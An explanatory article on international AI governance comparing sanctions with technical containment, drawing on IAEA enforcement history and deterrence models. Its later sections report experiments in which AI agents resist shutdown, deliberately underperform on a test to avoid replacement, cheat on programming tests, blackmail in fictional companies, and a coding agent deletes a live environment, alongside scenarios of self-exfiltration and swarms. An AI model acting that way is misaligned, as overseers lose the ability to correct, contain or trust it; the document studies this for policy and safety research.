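# Sanctions and Technical Containment in International AI Institutions

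## Misuse, loss of control and the international bodies proposed for AI

Sanctions and technical containment are two ways for an international institution to respond to serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). A sanction is a penalty that governments, courts or an international body impose on a state, company or person for breaking a rule. Containment cuts an AI system off from the computers, networks and other resources it needs to act or spread. Arms-control institutions have relied mainly on sanctions. As of December 2026, no international agency has the power to inspect or restrict advanced AI, so the subject consists largely of proposals, many borrowing from nuclear arms control.

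If a government signs a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, then trains a model that exceeds the cap in an undeclared data centre, an international body needs inspectors who can find the data centre, evidence that other governments will accept, and a penalty that outweighs the value of the secret model. Diplomats may spend months on this. The threat of a penalty works by changing the minds of the offender's leaders, who have an economy and a reputation to protect.

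Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and the agent copies itself onto rented servers in three countries and keeps working after the company tries to stop it. No government has broken any rules, and both the company and its government want the agent stopped, so threatening either of them adds little. The international body has to hear of the escape within hours. It also needs engineers who can find where the copies are running, and people in all three countries with the authority to disconnect machines.

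### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by people or states to cause harm. The government's secret training run breaks a rule, and it becomes misuse if the government then uses the model to attack, for example, a neighbour's power grid.

The most widely shared definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts guided. The definition covers cases where one or more AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "extremely costly" or impossible. A thief who steals a model and runs it has control of it, so the theft counts as misuse because the definition requires that the system be outside "anyone's" control. The cost condition excludes cases where an agent disobeys and its operators quickly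 switch it off. A case where a system acts outside its operators' authority but they regain control at limited cost is usually called a control incident here.

Loss-of-control incidents can still cause harm. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes one from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix and instead deleted the live software environment and rebuilt it. The service was down for 13 hours.

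Nobody knows how likely a full loss of control is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would require AI systems that are capable of undermining human control, tend to use that capability, and are deployed with the access to do so. Experts disagree about all three conditions. The report judged that systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities, based on evidence from before December 2025. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a more recent sceptical paper, found only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios. It still recommends continued monitoring, partly because better measurement would guard against both overreaction and inaction. If the sceptics are right, an agency would have little to do if it dealt only with full loss of control, but plenty if it also handled control incidents.

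Misuse and loss of control can also occur in the same event. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, someone might design or instruct a system to escape control out of malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or emotional attachment to the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts the deliberate release of a highly autonomous system among the routes to loss of control. If a group releases a self-copying agent and then cannot recall it, the group has both misused AI and caused a loss of control. Courts can punish the group, but the agent keeps running in the meantime.

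### Three degrees

The gap between a broken software service and the end of human control is enormous, and a treaty would have to draw lines somewhere inside it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, looked for those lines in what other people had written. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They then plotted each one by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the chain of harm), with economic cost standing in for both. They distinguish three degrees:

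- Deviation covers events that do some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. It ends at about $1.4 billion in losses. The figure comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event from $1 billion upwards; Stix and colleagues adjusted it for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.
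- Strict loss of control covers harm that is maximal and permanent, such as human extinction.

Of the three degrees of loss of control described by Stix and colleagues, deviation roughly corresponds to a control incident, and bounded loss of control matches the "extremely costly" half of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition. The highest degree fits less well. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that control could be impossible to regain even if humanity survives, since people might live on indefinitely in a marginal position. Stix and colleagues left this kind of human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, and it has no obvious place among their three degrees.

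The numbers from Stix and colleagues also call for some caution. On the chart's logarithmic scale, a loss of *d* dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(*d*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which puts one dollar at 0, the $1.4 billion line at 62 and $550 trillion at 100. But they used the same cost estimate for both axes, so the persistence axis adds no information. A system that nobody could switch off but that had done little damage so far would score low on both axes, even though an emergency body would want to catch it early. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, and none falls in the deviation range, where the Amazon outage and most other known incidents presumably belong. Stix and colleagues say the boundaries are meant to guide intuition.

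Even rough degrees of loss of control are useful, because the official definitions differ so widely. The code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues observe that a system that cheats on a test arguably meets that description already. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, requires a failure of human oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An agency using the European wording might have to answer several calls a day, while one using the *International AI Safety Report 2026* might receive none until very late. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the study,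 sensibly concludes that each degree calls for its own legal duties and response. A treaty could, for instance, require deviations to be reported and reserve extraordinary measures for anything worse.

### Adversarial and accidental cases

Regaining control is also harder if the system resists. Gruetzemacher calls a case adversarial when an advanced system intentionally seeks to undermine human control. "Intentionally" need not imply that the system has a mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception, evasion of oversight and similar capabilities only by a system's observable behavior.

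In accidental cases, the harm comes from how systems interact. Many agents might bid against one another for electricity, or for cash in a financial market, faster than any person can follow, and drain the supply before anyone intervenes. Gruetzemacher compares such a cascade to a flash crash on a stock exchange. A circuit breaker suits this case because no system is trying to escape and the cascade stops once someone breaks the connections. Engineers prepare this shutdown or slowdown in advance, and it triggers automatically at a set threshold and is easy to reset. Gruetzemacher argues that against an adversary, which adapts, officials should escalate their measures deliberately and hold each step until they have verified that the threat is gone.

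Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial cases further, by how capable the system is and how deeply it is embedded in important infrastructure. A weak system with little access is a "nuisance rogue", which may resist being shut down but is not hard to contain. Weak agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and household devices form a swarm, which is hard to eradicate because it is so widely spread. The worst case is a capable system that is already entrenched. Before becoming entrenched, a capable system passes through what he calls the self-exfiltration window, a short period in which it has broken free but still depends on computers that people can identify. This window is the best argument for an international body that can move fast, because a committee that needs a week to convene will miss it.

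"Slow capture" is an accidental type of loss of control in which societies rely on AI for years, until nobody can run vital services without it and oversight has severely weakened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control and mostly sets it aside. Slow capture offers no moment when an emergency team could intervene, so it is a matter for ordinary regulation.

Responders may also struggle to tell the types of emergency apart. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that deeply embedded systems can interact in ways that look like an attack but result from complexity. If an emergency plan required responders to confidently identify the cause before acting, they would often start too late.

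### The IAEA and the calls for an AI equivalent

The usual model for an international AI body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and prevent its use in weapons. Under its safeguards, governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count, seal, film and sample it to verify that none has gone into bombs. If they find a breach, the case can go to the United Nations (UN) Security Council. The agency also helps states with safety and emergencies. It writes safety standards, reviews power plants at a government's invitation, and passes on warnings and offers of help after an accident, under two conventions adopted after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Safeguards inspectors have to allow for a government that cheats, while emergency staff normally deal with a government that has lost control of something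 and wants to regain it. The IAEA cannot order a reactor to shut down in either role, because that power stays with the state.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) draws on the IAEA's safeguards role. In it, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. This authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deploy systems and how they secure them. Tracking computing power and energy use would help make this workable. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow, before any agency existed. These powers all concern developers' compliance with the rules, and the post has no provision for a system that has already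 escaped.

Altman returned to the idea in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as also wanting such a body to have "the ability to rapidly respond to change and circumstances". The quote leaves unclear whether he meant an emergency service or an agency that revises its rules quickly when the technology changes.

Events since then have pushed governments towards the emergency reading. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) records that the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including possible loss of human control, on 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environments. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the meeting that international dialogue "cannot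 be allowed to drift toward global governance". Yet ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed that same month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. One agreement is thin evidence, but it suggests that governments hostile to an inspectorate may still accept arrangements for accidents. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that in November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop a common framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

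### The steps of an emergency response

Existing rules give little guidance on what such a body would do in an emergency. Bollinger and colleagues argue that risk-based regulation assumes people can foresee harms, that ethics guidelines depend on voluntary compliance, and that learning from experience assumes mistakes are reversible. Computer security specialists offer more guidance, and Gruetzemacher finds that plans for loss of control mostly follow their standard sequence of detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat, and recovery.

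That sequence suits an organisation defending its own network. Across borders, somebody also has to tell the other countries, and somebody has to find out whether a person or a state was behind the event, because the answer decides whether the government concerned should face sanctions or receive help. An international response therefore has six steps:

1. Detect: notice that a system is acting outside its operators' authority, and check that the alarm is real.
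2. Report: tell the authorities at home and in any country the system may reach.
3. Attribute: establish which system acted, who ran it and whether anyone directed the act.
4. Contain: cut the system off from the computers, networks and other resources it needs to act or spread.
5. Neutralize: remove the contained system, including stored copies, so that services can safely resume.
6. Recover: repair the damage, including whatever the containment itself broke.

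In a real emergency, the early steps will happen out of order. Some events could move too fast for people to make decisions, and Gruetzemacher wants containment to work even where detection and verification work badly, so engineers may be disconnecting servers long before anyone knows who was responsible. He is much stricter about neutralizing a system before lifting containment. If a copy survives on a forgotten device when the networks are reconnected, responders will have to start over.

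## How sanctions act on states that break an agreement

A government that hides a training run from inspectors deliberately breaks its agreement, a problem other governments have dealt with for decades under nuclear safeguards. The IAEA can refer a breach to the UN Security Council but cannot fine a state or block its trade, so the Council has to impose any serious penalty, and the customs offices and banks of individual countries have to enforce it.

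### From inspection to penalty

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the first half of the process. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the agency's Director General, who sends the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. If the Board finds that the state has broken its obligations, it calls on the state to remedy the violation and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Statute uses "shall" throughout, so the procedure is automatic in theory, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out. In practice, someone can stop or delay it at every step.

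| Step | Who acts | Who can block or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors | The inspected state, by refusing access |
| Finding of non-compliance | Board of Governors, by simple majority | A majority that prefers to wait; nobody has a veto |
| Referral to the Security Council | Board of Governors, by simple majority | The same majority, even after a finding |
| Sanctions | Security Council, with nine of 15 votes | Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), or seven members who withhold their votes |
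| Enforcement | National governments | Each government, within its own borders |

The agency has some minor penalties of its own, but they only hurt a state that wants the agency's help. If a state fails to correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for nuclear materials and equipment back. The General Conference of all members can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

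### Iran and North Korea

In November 2003 the IAEA Director General reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and the places where it processed and stored it. The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until 24 September 2005. Twenty-two members voted in favour, Venezuela voted against and 12 abstained, according to the UK government's *U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Board Resolution* (2005). The resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), postponed a decision on the "timing and content" of the report to the Security Council. In November the Board delayed the report again to give Iran another chance to choose diplomacy, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006). On 4 February 2006 the Board voted to refer the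 case to the Council.

On 31 July 2006 the Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium by 31 August, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council imposes nuclear sanctions on Iran* (2006). Iran continued, and on 23 December the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737, 15 months after the Board's finding and 37 months after the Director General's report. The resolution required all states to block trade with Iran in sensitive nuclear and missile goods and to freeze the assets of listed people and organisations. The Council also promised to suspend these measures for as long as Iran suspended enrichment.

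The Security Council limited its sanctions on Iran to get a unanimous vote. In the United Nations' meeting record, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), China's delegate described the sanctions as limited and reversible, and Russia's insisted that other cooperation with Iran should continue. A penalty that every permanent member can accept will usually be milder than the one the most worried member wanted.

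Iran ignored most of what the UN Security Council demanded between 2006 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). It then accepted limits on its programme in a 2015 deal with six powers, which lifted the UN sanctions. The negotiators wanted a way to restore the sanctions without risking a veto, so they reversed the usual voting rule in an arrangement diplomats call snapback. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Vetoing that resolution would let the sanctions return.

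France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened a formal dispute with Iran on 14 January 2020 but did not trigger snapback until 28 August 2025, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1972* (2025) records. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of sanctions under snapback, but the three governments spent years hoping for a settlement before they used it. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal to keep them lifted for six more months got the same number a week later. The sanctions returned on 27 September, 68 months after the dispute began.

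They had also triggered the penalty without help from the Board, which was running its own procedure. The Board found Iran in non-compliance for a second time on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The Board referred this finding to the Council almost 15 months later, on 9 September 2026. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, considered concrete action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes.

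Pressure on a state to comply can also lead it to restrict inspections. In November 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution urging Iran to account for its enriched uranium. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. As of September 2026, the IAEA still could not verify how much of it was left.

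Enforcement has also been patchy. The European Union restored its own sanctions two days after the UN's, but gave companies until 1 January 2026 to carry out many existing contracts. Russia denied that the UN sanctions had returned. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," its delegate said, in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. A panel of experts was supposed to report violations, but the Council had to appoint it by consensus and never did. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate on 17 September 2026. The sanctions remain in force, but there is no panel to report violations.

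North Korea's case went much more slowly. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April 1993 and referred the case immediately. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years. After that agreement collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board referred the case again in February 2003. The Council first imposed nuclear sanctions on North Korea on 14 October 2006, five days after the country tested a bomb, but North Korea has kept its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored these sanctions and had documented Russia's own violations (Kenyon, 2026, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*).

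| Case | Start | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first finding | September 2005 | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | 15 |
| Iran, dispute under the 2015 deal | January 2020 | Return of UN sanctions, September 2025 | 68 |
| Iran, second finding | June 2025 | Referral only, September 2026 | 15 |
| North Korea, first finding | April 1993 | First nuclear sanctions, October 2006 | 162 |

Some of this delay was deliberate and perhaps sensible. The 1994 agreement delayed North Korea's plutonium programme, and a Council that punishes at once gives up the chance to negotiate a correction. But diplomats had time to wait because building a bomb takes years.

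### When a threat deters

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening a cost afterwards. In its simplest form, a threat deters a violation when

*p* × *S* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the violator will pay the penalty, *S* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain from the violation. All three are the violator's own estimates, so a reliable inspectorate that nobody believes in deters nobody.

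Suppose a government expects to gain $10 billion from a secret training run, and the penalty would cost it $30 billion. It thinks inspectors have an 80% chance of finding the run. If they do, there is a 90% chance that an international board confirms the breach, and then a 70% chance that the Security Council acts and other countries enforce its decision. Multiplying the three gives the probability of a penalty, *p* ≈ 0.5. The expected penalty is therefore about $15 billion, more than the expected gain, so the government should comply.

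Delay can weaken a penalty's deterrent effect because leaders often care less about distant costs, which may fall on their successors. If this government discounts a cost by one-sixth for each year of delay, the penalty is worth only $8.7 billion to it today when it is three years away, so cheating becomes worthwhile. Iran had roughly three years between the Director General's 2003 report and the first sanctions. Delay may also give the violator time to become harder to punish, as North Korea did by building a bomb.

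The prospect of a veto weakens deterrence even more. Suppose the penalty is prompt, but the government has an ally among the permanent members, which cuts the chance of effective Council action from 70% to 20%. Then *p* falls to 0.14 and the expected penalty to $4.3 billion. To restore deterrence, the Council would have to threaten a penalty of almost $70 billion, which the ally would be even less likely to allow.

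A permanent member of the UN Security Council that breaks an agreement can veto any sanctions against itself, so even the threat of a large UN penalty is unlikely to deter it. This is a serious problem for AI because the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have vetoes. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, observe that IAEA-style monitoring has mostly applied to regional powers, and that great powers have never submitted to anything as invasive. They also find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Other governments could still sanction a great power without a binding UN decision, as many have done to Russia.

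Sanctions can also limit what a state is able to do, which the simple condition leaves out. In resolution 1737, the Security Council said its measures were meant both to persuade Iran to comply and to constrain its development of sensitive technology. The second purpose is closer to deterrence by denial, which means preventing an act by making it unlikely to succeed. A ban on selling centrifuge parts can slow a nuclear programme even if the government never changes its mind. Export controls on AI chips work in the same way and do not depend on the target state believing a threat.

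### How often sanctions change behaviour

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed, Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues examined 204 episodes since the First World War. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 for how far the target moved towards what the sanctioning governments wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. An episode was a success if the two scores multiplied to at least 9. By this measure, 34% of episodes succeeded. The rate was about half when governments wanted a modest change of policy, and around 30% when they wanted to weaken a rival's military. A demand to abandon a leading AI project would presumably be among the harder cases.

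Robert Pape thought even a third was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of the study that produced that figure, and accepted only five. He judged that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were trade disputes that he did not count as sanctions, and three were unclear. This lowered the success rate to about 4% of the 115 cases.

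Much of this dispute is about what sanctions are supposed to achieve. Pape wanted to know whether they could replace military force, so he did not count them as successful where force had decided the outcome. Elliott replied that governments rarely use sanctions alone, and that sanctions can be worth using if they add to other pressure. Whether they add to other pressure seems the more useful question for an AI treaty, since its members would also have diplomacy, export controls and perhaps military threats. But Pape's count is a good reason not to design a treaty that relies on economic penalties alone.

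Whether Iran counts as a success for sanctions depends on when the outcome is judged. Researchers would have recorded a failure in 2010 and might have recorded a success in 2015, though it is debatable how much credit belonged to the much harsher American and European sanctions. By 2026 the case looks like a failure again. But the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions while Iran was still keeping to the limits, and a government has little reason to comply if it expects penalties either way.

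*Targeted Sanctions* (2016), edited by Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho, examines UN sanctions since the early 1990s that were aimed at particular people, organisations or goods. The sanctions forced a change of behaviour in only about 10% of episodes, but constrained what the targets could do in a little over a quarter.

All these figures may still understate what sanctions achieve, because they leave out threats that worked. If a government backs down when its trading partners threaten sanctions, the case never enters a list of imposed sanctions, so the list mostly covers governments that had already decided to endure them. Daniel Drezner made this argument in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). He found that many American disputes ended at the threat stage and brought larger concessions than those where sanctions followed. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi have since compiled a dataset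 of 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 that includes both threatened and imposed sanctions.

The reply is a good one, and it matters for treaties because their penalties are meant to work without being used. But it is hard to test. Governments may threaten sanctions where they already expect to succeed, and no dataset can list the violations that leaders considered and dropped. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of safeguards non-compliance in the IAEA's history. That could mean that the threat of exposure and punishment works, that most governments never wanted a bomb, or that inspectors missed some that did. AI would be a harder test of deterrence, because far more governments want advanced AI than have ever wanted nuclear weapons.

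### The same chain in proposed AI agreements

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2021) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled closely on the IAEA. It would enforce a few global "red lines" through graduated measures. The main red line would forbid weaponizing AI, which for Chesterman includes developing systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. The agency would be an expert body that draws its authority from states. A sufficiently grave AI emergency could go to the Security Council, though how the Council might order action in an emergency is a separate question from how it punishes a breach.

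Chesterman acknowledges the weakness of this arrangement. He calls enforcement the biggest hurdle for international law, but argues that stricter laws would attract fewer members. He proposes, in part, a bargain like the IAEA's, in which states accept limits in return for access to the technology's benefits. The bargain would help enforce the agreement as well as attract members, because an agency that supplied computing power or models could withdraw them without asking the Security Council, though withdrawal would have little effect on a country that builds its own.

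Chesterman also wants states to prevent the use of any AI system that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. Without such a rule, the chain might stop at its first step. He accepts that sophisticated actors would evade the rule, and that identifying those responsible for a rogue system might be impossible.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt development of AI far more capable than humans, proposes a more drastic version. Under its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and monitor AI chips. Members would normally respond to a dangerous violation first with economic sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, members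 could take "protective actions" ranging from cyber sabotage to military attacks on the hardware.

This avoids the delay and the veto, largely by replacing punishment with denial. Destroying a data centre stops the training run even if its owners want to continue. But it also removes the checks that make the nuclear chain slow. A government acting on faulty intelligence could start a war, and if the suspected violator were the United States or China, the war would be with a nuclear power. The threat is most credible against countries that could not build such a system soon anyway.

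In its ordinary form, the chain from inspection to sanctions rests on several assumptions:

- Inspectors can identify the violator. Uranium traces at an undeclared site point to the government that controls the site. A program on rented servers may not point to anyone.
- The violator has something to lose that other governments can reach, such as trade, bank accounts or diplomatic standing. Whether an AI system has anything comparable is doubtful.
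- There is time to decide. Even the faster of the two first findings took 15 months to produce a penalty.
- The harm stops if the violator changes its policy. Iran's leaders could order engineers to switch off their centrifuges, but a government whose AI system has escaped may be unable to recall it.

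## Why the threat of punishment may not reach an AI system

An AI system running on rented servers may have no economy or diplomatic standing for governments to threaten. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on defence planning, concludes that a powerful system outside human control "cannot be coerced by the promise of retaliation". Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the weaker claim that some models change their behaviour when they face a penalty, but often in ways nobody wanted.

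A threat deters only if its target meets five conditions:

1. It receives the threat.
2. It cares about the loss. For an AI system, this only has to mean that its behaviour changes with the size of the loss, whether or not it feels anything.
3. It connects the loss with the forbidden act.
4. It believes the threat.
5. It expects to avoid the loss if it complies.

### Receiving the threat

The simplest way to get a threat to an AI system is to write it into the system's instructions. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this with 12 language models, each playing a purchasing assistant at a fictional company. A state environmental rule required certified vendors for large purchases. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost the company $2,400. When the instructions included no fine, Google's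 Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified vendor every time. When they described an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, its compliance fell to 34%. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it returned to 100%. The small fine seems to have worked as a price for breaking the rule. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B complied every time with or without the small fine, so the effect of a penalty differs between models.

These threats reached the models, but the company would have paid the fines. An escaped system is also harder to reach with a threat, because it may no longer read messages from its operators, and a copy working on a narrow task may never see a government's announcement.

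### Having something to lose

A system with almost any definite objective has a reason to keep itself running, because it can do little towards that objective once it is off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) uses this argument to explain why even a system without feelings might resist shutdown. The paper also considers systems whose main goal is their own shutdown. Threatening such a system with shutdown would give it a reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent.

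The philosopher Elliott Thornley has turned the argument into a theorem, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In the theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone presses it. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans ahead, and that it does not mind tampering with the button as such. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably act to prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad replies that some natural solutions drop the assumption about tampering. He also points out that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying switched on may serve some of them and damage others.

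The experiments are just as open to argument. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that moving on to the next problem would trigger a shutdown. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. The resistance therefore looks more like persistence with an assigned task than an attempt to survive.

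Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, tried to separate the two. They ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or give up access. Agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of the 6,944 runs. The rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a controlled subset, agents blocked the outcome in 24% of runs when they faced permanent deletion and 12% when they faced only a restricted mode. The size of the loss therefore mattered on average, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate barely changed.

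In one pair of scenarios, agents took a short knowledge test. They gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. The prospect of deletion deterred some agents from doing well.

But an agent may also be protecting something other than itself. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, a coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, and in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. Anyone who threatens a system with shutdown would need to know what it is trying to preserve. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated earlier evidence of self-preservation as weak, partly because researchers had made the threat so conspicuous. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios are artificial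 too, but they varied the stakes and kept the rest of each scenario fixed, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

### Connecting the loss with the act

A threat can also punish the wrong behavior. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave 44 model versions the same 20 programming tasks. In each task, one of five automatic tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass it only by cheating. Agents cheated in 64.7% of runs without any pressure, and in 61.4% when told that failure would mean shutdown and replacement. The warning made little difference, but it threatened to punish failing rather than cheating, so any incentive it created was an incentive to cheat.

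In an earlier experiment, reported in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tried to deter cheating by telling some agents that a human auditor would review every change they made to a file. The warning's effect was not statistically significant after correction. However, adding one sentence stating that the written specification took priority eliminated cheating in all 280 runs that included it. Much of the cheating may have come from unclear instructions, which no penalty would fix.

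In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) imposed sanctions on ten agents in a simulated town. The agents all ran on one Grok model and could steal, punch, intimidate and set fire to buildings. In the fairest test of deterrence, agents could report an offence from anywhere, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the same agent offended again, typically within an hour of simulated time. One agent received 54 of the 57. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict, so being caught was hardly a loss.

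The other nine agents may have responded to the sanctions. In an earlier set of runs, they committed 39 offences when nobody enforced the rules, and 18 and 9 under two versions of enforcement. With five runs per condition, this is only suggestive. The researchers were also testing enforcement software they had designed themselves.

Punishing one offender is also supposed to warn others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something close to this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that contained a faulty test, and many could see a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, a reviewing AI rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the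 record still went on to cheat.

Rejection is a weak stand-in for punishment, though, because it was only a label and the cheating teammate lost nothing. The record also included the cheating code, which gave other agents a method that worked. Okamoto and colleagues instead told their purchasing assistants that another company had been fined. Under weak enforcement, compliance rose from 8% to 92% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but an example seems to deter better when the offender loses something.

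### Believing the threat

An AI system may interpret a threat as part of a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, placed 16 models in fictional companies, some of which planned to replace them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% where it stated that it was a test. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller drop in self-preservation, from 68% to 60%, when they told agents that they were being evaluated.

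The purchasing experiment suggests that news of past enforcement can make a threat more believable. An agency that has never shut down an escaped system would have no such record to cite.

### The missing assurance

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat must come with an assurance that the target will be spared if he complies. For example, "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops.

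Let *p* be the chance of shutdown after defiance, *q* the chance of shutdown after compliance, and *L* the loss that shutdown would mean for the system. On average, defiance costs the system *pL* and compliance costs it *qL*, so the force of the threat is

(*p* − *q*) × *L*

In the basic condition for deterring a state, *q* was zero. Suppose instead that *L* is 100 and *p* is 0.6. If a compliant system has a 50% chance of shutdown, the threat's force is 10. If that chance falls to 5%, the force is 55. Raising *p* to 0.9 while leaving *q* at 0.5 would give 40, so in this example a believable promise not to shut down compliant systems adds more force than near-certain punishment.

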